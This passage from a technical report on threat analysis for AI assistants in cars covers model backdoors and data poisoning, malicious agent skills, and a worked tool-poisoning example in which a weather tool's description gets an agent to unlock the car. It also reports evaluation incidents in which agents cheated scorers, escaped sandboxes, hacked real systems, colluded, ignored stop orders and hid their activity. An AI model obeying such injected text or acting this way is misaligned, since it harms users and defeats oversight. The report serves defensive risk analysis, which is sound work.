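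These runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents. That amount is feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public training dataset. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts. This was a single run, and another with twenty times as many poisoned documents gave 0.8 per cent, so neither figure is precise.

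The evidence on whether larger models are easier to compromise is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that they were, and expect the same of commercial models, which are far larger than any they could afford to train. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a different trend for poison that makes a model favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. A general preference may be easier to train away than a rule tied to a trigger, but these experiments did not compare the two directly.

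An enormous training set is therefore no longer a reason to dismiss poisoning. But the experiments don't show that an outsider could plant a working unlock command in a commercial model.

### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Before release, a carmaker tests the assistant on requests that owners are likely to make, and a backdoored model can pass all of these tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general ability tests before post-training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

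Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. A ten-character trigger drawn from a set of 100 characters has 10²⁰ possible forms.

A company's tests are more likely to include a backdoor's trigger by chance if the trigger is an ordinary word or phrase. If the attacker chose the carmaker's name, realistic test requests would probably contain it. The tester could still miss the backdoor by running each request only once. If the trigger produces the command in 8 per cent of runs, there is a 92 per cent chance that the command won't appear in a single run, and about a 7 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of 32 runs.

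### Fine-tuning, model files and hosting

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which a carmaker might use to teach a general model about its cars. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

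Companies often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker could poison the data by getting a job with one. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning through the web. If a carmaker fine-tunes on customers' conversations, an attacker doesn't need such a job, because any customer can contribute to the data.

After training, an attacker can tamper with the model file or offer a backdoored copy under a familiar name. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold code that runs when somebody loads the model. A scanner can look for malicious code, but it will find none if the attacker has altered only the weights, because those are just numbers.

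If the model runs on a server, an intruder on that server could replace the model, rewrite its system instructions or read the owner's requests. Many of these attacks begin with an ordinary software flaw. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that a code injection flaw can let an attacker manipulate the model's input, which then affects users and other agents. Carmakers already know how to analyze such flaws, but a carmaker that rents the model usually can't inspect the server.

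### Updates after the review

A review covers only the version that the reviewer saw. This is a particular problem for skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. A skill can tell the agent to fetch more instructions from a web address, and the publisher can change those instructions after the review without changing the skill.

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated this with its own harmless skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that AIR swapped the content behind the skill's link after the skill had passed review. AIR claims to have reached 26,000 agents, but that is the firm's own count, and it sells security products.

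Criminals have used a similar delay, cloning existing AI skills and later adding code that steals credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026). One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although a download doesn't prove that credentials were stolen.

A carmaker's own updates need the same analysis. An attacker who takes over the update channel could send a backdoored model to every car at once, and the backdoor might not show in the model's ordinary behaviour.

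### Extensions that users add

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it all the user's rights on the computer, so the publisher of a malicious skill doesn't need to break in. The publisher can attack through a script or through plain-language instructions to the agent. A conventional malware scanner may find the script but has little to look for in the instructions.

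ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, had both problems in early 2026. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*, 2026). Of these, 335 included instructions for the user to install a "prerequisite" that was really a program for stealing passwords and other data. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a later count of at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, 677 of them from one account.

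ClawHub responded by having the malware-scanning service VirusTotal check every skill. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that skills are rescanned daily and blocked automatically if VirusTotal flags them as malicious. Even so, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One had avoided detection partly because it contained a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, and many scanners skip very large files.

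Another of the five skills, money-radar, offered comparisons of banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. By editing the list, the publisher could change the agent's recommendations after installation without any action by the user. The user received what looked like independent advice and had no reason to suspect malware. ClawHub removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

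An extension that recommends car parks could work honestly for months before its publisher adds one where a thief is waiting.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ widely. Koi's figures for ClawHub, which had just been the target of a large campaign, come to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from two other registries and confirmed only 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent. They searched for suspicious patterns, then ran 4,287 candidates in isolation with a 60-second limit and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. That method would miss a skill that waits a week before acting, so 157 is a minimum. An analyst shouldn't use either percentage as the chance that an owner will install a malicious skill.

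Most of these attacks are familiar from other software. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 per cent relied on a fake prerequisite. It describes most of the sample as ordinary supply-chain malware in a new form.

A skill can also be risky without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills had some configuration that carried out a malicious action. The TARA analyst therefore has to consider what a non-malicious extension could do with the car's tools if someone else misused it.

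### Tool descriptions as an attack path

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic developed. Each tool's name and description help the model decide when to use it. In tool poisoning, an attacker who runs a tool server can put instructions in the name or description. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the model processes these instructions as legitimate context when the agent lists its tools.

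For the car, the attack could go as follows:

1. The owner connects a free weather tool to the agent.
2. The agent's software fetches the tool's description and copies it into the context.
3. The description says that the agent must unlock the car before every forecast to "calibrate the temperature sensor".
4. The owner asks whether it will rain, and the agent calls the unlock tool.

The weather tool has no access to the car, but its description alone can influence how the agent uses another tool, even if the weather tool never runs. An analyst who checks only what each new tool can do would rate it as harmless.

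Some tool servers also pass on the user's credentials when they contact another service. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of tool servers that change behind an unchanged name, points out that the other service's log then attributes the server's actions to the user. If a malicious server unlocked the car this way, the carmaker's records would list the owner as the person who unlocked it.

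### Stolen models and leaked training data

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by sending it many inputs and training a copy on the outputs. The face-matching model is in every car the carmaker sells, so an attacker can buy one car and try to read the file at leisure. A model on a server is harder to copy directly, but anyone with an account can send it inputs.

The theft itself harms only the carmaker, so a TARA that covers only harm to road users rates its impact as negligible and its risk value as 1, however easy the theft is. If the carmaker adds an impact category for business harm and rates the loss as major, the same theft has a risk value of 3 at medium feasibility.

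The theft can also change the ratings of other attacks. Suppose an attack path scores 21 points, 11 of them because the attacker needs strictly confidential knowledge of the model. If a thief publishes the weights, the score falls to 10 and the feasibility rises from low to high. The analyst should therefore record the theft both as a separate threat scenario and as a step in these attack paths.

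Extracting training data can harm both road users and other people. If the assistant reveals another owner's journeys, the ordinary privacy category covers the damage, because that owner is a road user. But training data from the web may include the telephone number of someone who has never been near the car. On a strict reading, that person isn't a road user, so the analysis excludes them. The carmaker can avoid this gap by extending the privacy rating to anyone whose data the model may have learned.

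### What component lists and signatures prove

In ordinary software supply-chain analysis, a component list, often called a software bill of materials, names the parts of a product and their versions. When somebody finds a flaw in one part, the manufacturer can see which products contain it. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Both remain useful for AI components, but they prove less about a model:

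| Evidence | What it proves about a model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version in a component list | Which model the supplier says is in the product | Whether the model has a backdoor |
| List of training datasets | Which sources the developer declares | Whether those sources contain poisoned documents |
| Signature on the model file | The file is the one that the key holder signed | Whether somebody had compromised the model before that |

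An engineer who doubts a conventional software component can often read its source code, or rebuild the program and compare the result with the supplier's file. Neither check works well for a model, because a reader can't tell from the weights what they do, and repeating the training is very expensive. Even a complete copy of the training data would be hard to check, because somebody would have to find 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens.

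A signature would stop the file replacement in the example if the carmaker checked it against the real developer's key. It would not protect against poisoned training data, because the developer would sign the model without knowing about the backdoor. With a rented model, the carmaker doesn't receive a model file, so it has no signature to check.

A list of an agent's software and models is also incomplete unless it includes the agent's tools, extensions and permissions. Chu has published a format for an agent component list, called an ABOM, with a program that checks whether a list follows it. The vendor's list describes the agent as sold, so it is outdated as soon as the owner adds a skill.

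*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that no marketplace ties a publisher to a verified identity, so even if skills were signed, a signature might show only that two skills came from the same anonymous account. If a skill fetches its instructions from a web address, the publisher can also replace those instructions without invalidating the signature.

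## Can the component cause damage when nobody is attacking?

The threats described so far all come from someone who means harm, such as a thief or a dishonest publisher. An agent can also do damage while carrying out its user's request.

Suppose the car in the example has a petrol engine that the owner can start from her phone. The engine stops after ten minutes unless she starts it again. One winter evening she tells her agent to have the car warm when she leaves in the morning, but she oversleeps. The agent restarts the engine each time it stops, for more than an hour. The car is in a closed garage below the bedrooms, and carbon monoxide spreads into the house.

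### Between two analyses

A security analyst can record damage that the component causes without an attacker as a threat scenario, but can't give it a risk value. ISO/SAE don't require a person in a threat scenario, so "the agent keeps restarting the engine" is acceptable at that step. The next step requires a deliberate attack path and a human attacker, and this case has neither. Without an attack path, the analyst can't rate feasibility, which the risk value depends on.

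The safety engineers may also decide that the case is outside their scope. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or a departure from the intended design. Here the engine started on a valid command and stopped after ten minutes, as designed, and the agent kept the car warm, as the owner had asked. Each team can therefore reasonably conclude that the other is responsible for the case.

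AI companies have had similar trouble classifying what their own agents did. OpenAI concluded that the largest incident of 2026 was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers and users want. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of misalignment "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

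### Agents working for their own users

So far, the reported cases involve email, files and databases rather than cars. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her main Gmail account after it had worked correctly on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and carried on when she ordered it to stop. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua recounts the case in *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, an article about a later and larger loss.

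In that later case, from September 2026, a software developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair a collection of programs. He told it to work on copies of the files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes what followed. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last one involved clearing out an old test environment, in which 614 folders were really pointers to the live files. The agent followed the pointers and deleted what it found there. It removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, of which 48,218 belonged to the live environment. The stored history the developer could have used to restore them was also lost.

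*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds in April.

These accounts are not independent investigations. The one about the 48,218 files is based on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, and many readers blamed the developer for having no remote backup. The accounts are enough to show that such damage happens, but not how often.

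They do suggest what to look for in a car. In the file case, the agent had permission to delete files, so a permission check would have passed every deletion, even though the agent also had an instruction that should have protected the originals. Yue's trial on a test account didn't predict what happened on the real one, so a carmaker that tests an agent on a demonstration car with an empty calendar may miss similar failures. Even with a "stop" button, a user has no real chance to intervene within nine seconds.

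### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although nobody had directed them to attack either.

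Each agent's task was to exploit a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject it and kept looking for a way around this. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

Difficult tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

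Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It disclosed these incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later search found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. All were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

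The models differed in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company, assumed that it was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. That may have been luck, because the model usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points.

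Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. In September, after a closer analysis, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. An analyst who had classified the case by cause would have had to reclassify it within weeks, although the damage and the access that made it possible had not changed.

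The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience on a smaller number of runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
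| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But the behaviour also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the mistake doesn't fully explain it.

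Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that Mythos 5 exceeds its task, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is no better as a general estimate, because many of those 141,006 runs had no connection that a model could misuse. The gap between the two figures mostly reflects how often the models had both a reason and an opportunity to exceed their task.

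The circumstances of all three organisations' tests were unusual because the testers had asked the models to hack something and had removed or reduced the protection that customers get. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and estimates that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents. Much of this information comes from the organisations that ran the tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outside researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that each full investigation could take weeks or months.

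For a carmaker, the persistence behind the hacking is probably more relevant than the hacking itself. A driver won't ask the car's assistant to break into a server, but will often ask for something the assistant can't do within its limits. Filters that detect hacking wouldn't help in the garage either, because starting an engine is an ordinary command.

### When agents influence one another

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts are approximate because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading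 to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The messages led some agents to stop working on their own tasks and begin gathering access and information for the group. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover harm to real systems. Another agent then gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

AISI saw a weaker version, in which one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent working alone. Agents that exceed their task therefore don't always work together, but an analyst can't rule it out.

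A household could easily have two agents with access to the same car, one for each partner. If both can write to a shared calendar, one agent can note that the car must be warm until nine, and the other can treat that note as an instruction. This can happen without either agent being hostile or either partner asking for it. The analyst should list every place that two agents can write to as an interface, even if its designers never meant it for communication. Rating each agent separately would also miss their combined effect, because the first might stop after two restarts and the second might then begin its own.

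### As a hazard for the safety engineers

Safety analysis seems the natural choice among existing procedures for the garage, because people could die there. The safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers functions that work as specified but aren't good enough for the situation, and misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adapts both to AI components in vehicles and concentrates on errors and shortcomings in a model's outputs.

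Under ISO 26262, whether the repeated starts count as a malfunction depends on how the engineers word the design intent. If remote starting should respond to every valid command, nothing has malfunctioned. If it should run the engine for ten minutes at a person's request, the repeated starts are unintended behaviour and the engineers can rate them. They would rate severity S3, the highest level, because the gas can kill, and controllability C3, the worst level, because people who are asleep can't react. Exposure is how often the dangerous situation arises, which here is a car in a closed garage connected to an occupied house. An analyst might rate exposure E2, a low probability.

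The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously the engineers must work to prevent the hazard. S3, C3 and the highest exposure, E4, give level D, and each step down in one rating lowers the result by one level. The garage therefore gets level B. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the agent misbehaves, which is an advantage because nobody can estimate it well.

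ISO 21448 fits the case more closely. The remote start met its specification, but the specification assumed that a person would decide on every start. The engineers would look for conditions that make this assumption hazardous, such as an owner who oversleeps, and then test for conditions they hadn't thought of. Both tasks are difficult because there are so many possible conditions. A lane-keeping function has to handle roads and weather, but an agent may receive any request that its owner can put into words.

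ISO/PAS 8800 helps most when the carmaker develops the model itself, because much of the evidence for the model's safety is about its training data, design and tests. A carmaker that rents a model has little of this evidence, and if the car's owner installs the agent, the carmaker has none.

Safety analysis also misses a good deal of damage because it deals with injury. An agent that leaves the car unlocked all afternoon, or sends the owner's travel plans to the wrong person, may cause serious loss without hurting anybody. All the damage users have reported from their own agents was of this kind.

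### As a threat source, like an insider

The security team could instead treat the agent as if it were an attacker. Companies already do something similar with employees by asking what harm an insider with their rights could do, whether out of carelessness, haste or malice. Anthropic similarly concluded from its own tests in July that advanced agents are "a substantial threat on their own", even in an environment that holds nothing sensitive.

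In the garage example, the asset is the remote start and the property is its authorised scope. The cause is that the agent repeats the command to complete its task, and the damage scenario is that the family is poisoned. In this form, the entry can be listed with the others in the TARA. The method isn't limited to injury, so it can also cover the agent leaving a car unlocked.

One objection is that feasibility ratings lose their meaning if the source of the threat has no intent. The ratings assume that somebody wants the result and may be put off by the effort. The agent in the garage has no intent to poison anyone. It also has all the access it needs, so the attack-potential method would give it 0 points. Every severe harm its tools could cause would then have high feasibility and a risk value of 5, and the analyst couldn't rank these harms.

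The incidents support part of this objection. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its models had no malicious intent and were working on the test problem. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If an analyst at Hugging Face had asked beforehand who would want to attack the company, and why, they would probably not have thought of an AI agent taking a test to which it already had the answer.

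But the behaviour was not accidental, even though it lacked malice. In OpenAI's records, an agent noted that the action was arguably unauthorised, and AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. For the victim, these were attacks, and an analyst can trace and rate their steps in the usual way. The objection applies mainly to the company whose own component does the damage.

That company can rate exposure and permissions instead of effort. Exposure is how often the agent will have a task that it could finish more easily by going beyond its authorised scope. Permissions are what it can then do without a person's approval. An analyst might rate three actions of the car's agent as follows:

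| Action | Impact | Exposure | Permissions | Rating in place of feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the engine until the owner comes | Severe | Several cold mornings a year | Acts alone | High | 5 |
| Unlocks every door because the boot is stuck | Moderate | A few deliveries a year | Acts alone | Medium | 2 |
| Releases the child lock during a journey | Severe | Rare | The driver has to confirm | Low | 3 |

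With 0 points for effort, the same three actions would have risk values of 5, 3 and 5. The new ratings distinguish the engine from the child lock, and they change when the design changes. For example, if the car would not start a third time until somebody pressed a button inside it, the agent would be just as persistent but could no longer fill the garage with gas.

The reply has some force because a team can investigate exposure. It can give the agent tasks that have no permitted solution and count how often the agent takes an action that isn't permitted. Anthropic did this with a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment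 was simulated. A carmaker would need figures for its own tasks, and new ones whenever the provider replaces the model.

Permissions may not show everything an agent can reach. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet, yet they reached it. The analyst should rate what the agent could reach if a barrier failed, not only what the list of tools allows. A company that replaces feasibility with exposure and permissions should label the result as its own extension. Otherwise a reader may compare a 5 for the garage with a 5 for a forged unlock message, although the two numbers measure different things.

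### As a weakness in the standard's own sense

ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", which does not require an attacker. Its examples include a missing requirement and a flaw in an operating procedure, such as misuse or poor user training. The remote start has no limit on total running time, which is a missing requirement. The agent tries again after every stop, which is a characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. Both meet the standard's definition of a weakness and therefore belong in the analysis.

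A weakness becomes a vulnerability only if somebody can exploit it as part of an attack path. Otherwise, it has no feasibility and again no risk value, so a busy team may record it and never return to it. But if a stranger writes to the agent that the owner won't leave until ten, and the agent keeps the engine running, there is an attacker and a path. The same weakness then gets a full rating, although the harm to the family is the same as it would be without an attacker.

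Starting with the weakness still makes sense, because neither team can use a definition to dismiss it. If it can injure somebody, the safety engineers rate it under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If it can cause theft, loss of data or loss of privacy, the security team rates it as a threat source, based on its exposure and permissions. The garage case could need both ratings, since an engine left running also uses up fuel, but the safety rating should decide how much work goes into preventing that case.

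Recording the weakness is also the only one of the three treatments that doesn't require the carmaker to know the agent. The carmaker can't rate the persistence of an agent that an owner connects later, but the carmaker's own function lacks a limit on running time, and an engineer can find that weakness before any agent does.

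## How should attack feasibility be rated once AI is involved?

AI complicates the feasibility rating of an attack on a car in two ways. First, an attacker can target the AI component, which may respond differently to the same input each time. The rating therefore needs a success rate, which the standard method lacks. Second, an attacker can use AI to attack any part of the car, including a door lock that contains no AI. This attacker is better equipped, so the existing scale needs new points.

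### The five factors for attacks on the component

The attack-potential approach adds up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment. Prompt injection scores close to 0 on most of these, while adversarial examples usually score higher.

Elapsed time is hard to rate because the attacker can write a hidden instruction in minutes but may need hundreds of attempts before a model follows one. The rating depends at least as much on how fast the attacker can try as on how well the model resists. Suppose each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success against a weak model and a 0.2 per cent chance against a strong one. On average, the attacker needs 5 attempts against the weak model and 500 against the strong one. At one minute each, 500 attempts take a little over eight hours, so both attacks fall within "up to 1 day" and score 0, even though the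 strong model is a hundred times more resistant. But if the owner's agent reads only one message a day, 500 attempts take more than a year and the attack scores 19.

An attacker needs little expertise to copy a published prompt injection, and a program may supply any expertise the attacker lacks. OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to find injections by sending one, observing the response and trying again. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios outside its training set, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but somebody else could build a similar program.

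The feasibility of a known prompt injection can fall as well as rise, because the developer may train the next model to resist it. One injection that GPT-Red discovered worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time, but it works against the later GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time. Publishing a hardware attack, by contrast, usually makes the next attack easier.

Knowledge of the item adds few points for an injection, because the attacker needs to know only what the agent reads and which tools it has, not the model's weights, and can find this out by buying the same car. Breier and Hou treat knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the manufacturer controls the information and that nobody can recover it from another unit of the same type. Having the weights does help an attacker make an adversarial patch, though a similar public model can serve as a surrogate.

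The window of opportunity describes access to the item. A thief can post a review of a car park without any such access, and the review can stay online for months, but the thief still has to be there when the car opens. A patch on a public road sign is easy to place, but it has only a few seconds to work as each car approaches. Both attacks usually need only standard equipment, such as a laptop, rented computing power and a printer.

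An analyst might score three attacks on the example car as follows:

| Factor | Hidden text in a review | Patch on a stop sign, made with a public model | Patch on a stop sign, made with the carmaker's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 3, high | 11, high | 22, low |

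The patch made with a public model gets a higher feasibility rating than the one made with the real weights, even though it is less likely to work. This is because the five factors measure what an attacker needs to carry out the attack, on the assumption that it then works. In road tests by Wang and colleagues, patches made with surrogate models failed every time in 28 of 30 combinations. A threat scenario takes the rating of its easiest path, so the hidden stop sign would get a high feasibility rating because of an attack that usually fails.

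Breier and Hou cite a study of driving models in which Schröder and Breier measured damage and effort with separate indicators. They concluded that a single value can't express the effort.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of working at least once in 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. The chance passes 50 per cent at the 35th attempt. To keep it below 10 per cent over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 0.1 per cent.

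The five factors omit p and include n only indirectly, through the time the attempts take. An analyst who rates injection as highly feasible therefore gives the same rating to a model that fails once in five attempts and one that fails once in five hundred.

The formula overstates the risk when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose an injection never works on 96 per cent of an agent's tasks and works half the time on the other 4 per cent, so its average success rate is 2 per cent. An attacker who repeats it 100 times on one randomly chosen task has about a 4 per cent chance of success, whereas the formula gives 87 per cent.

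Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations, averaging about five prompts, in which the attacker built on earlier replies. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports success rates against GPT-5.4 of 2.7 per cent for single prompts and 24.7 per cent for conversations. The formula predicts only 13 per cent for five independent attempts at 2.7 per cent each. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent, which is close to the formula's prediction. For Amazon's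 Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9 per cent for single prompts to 30.9 per cent for conversations.

Cisco's attacker could talk to the model and read its replies. A thief who hides text in a review gets no reply from the victim's agent, but can test the attack on a similar agent first.

For a carmaker, n can also be the number of cars. If 10,000 cars read the review and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of following it, the expected number of unlocked cars is 20. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the successes may cluster. If every car runs the same model, the review might unlock no cars for months and then hundreds after an update.

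### Measured success rates

Some developers now publish injection success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt:

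| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

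In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, by a modest margin at 10 or 15 attempts and a large one at 100 or more. Against Opus 4.6, the formula predicts a success rate of about 79 per cent after eight independent attempts, but the actual attacks took 200 to reach that rate. The formula works as a rough upper estimate for this kind of test, but it is unsuitable for hundreds of attempts.

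On the benchmark used for Opus 5, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos 5, 5.9 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 16.5 per cent against Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models did best. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the benchmark consists of 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. A real attacker can also write attacks that are not in the benchmark.

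#### What the agent is doing

How well a model resists attack can depend on where it is used. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 per cent of the time, even with safeguards. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. The rise from zero may be due to a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model.

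OpenAI's figures differ in a similar way between direct injections, which arrive in the user's own input, and indirect ones. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections and exceeds 97 per cent accuracy on several indirect benchmarks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's own results for the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent for direct injection and 97.13 per cent for indirect injection. The indirect figure applies to the thief's review, and its failure rate of 2.87 per cent would give an attacker a 35 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts.

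None of these tests used a car. An analyst can use a published rate as a starting point for the rating, but then needs to test with the car's own tools and the content its agent reads.

#### What a rate counts

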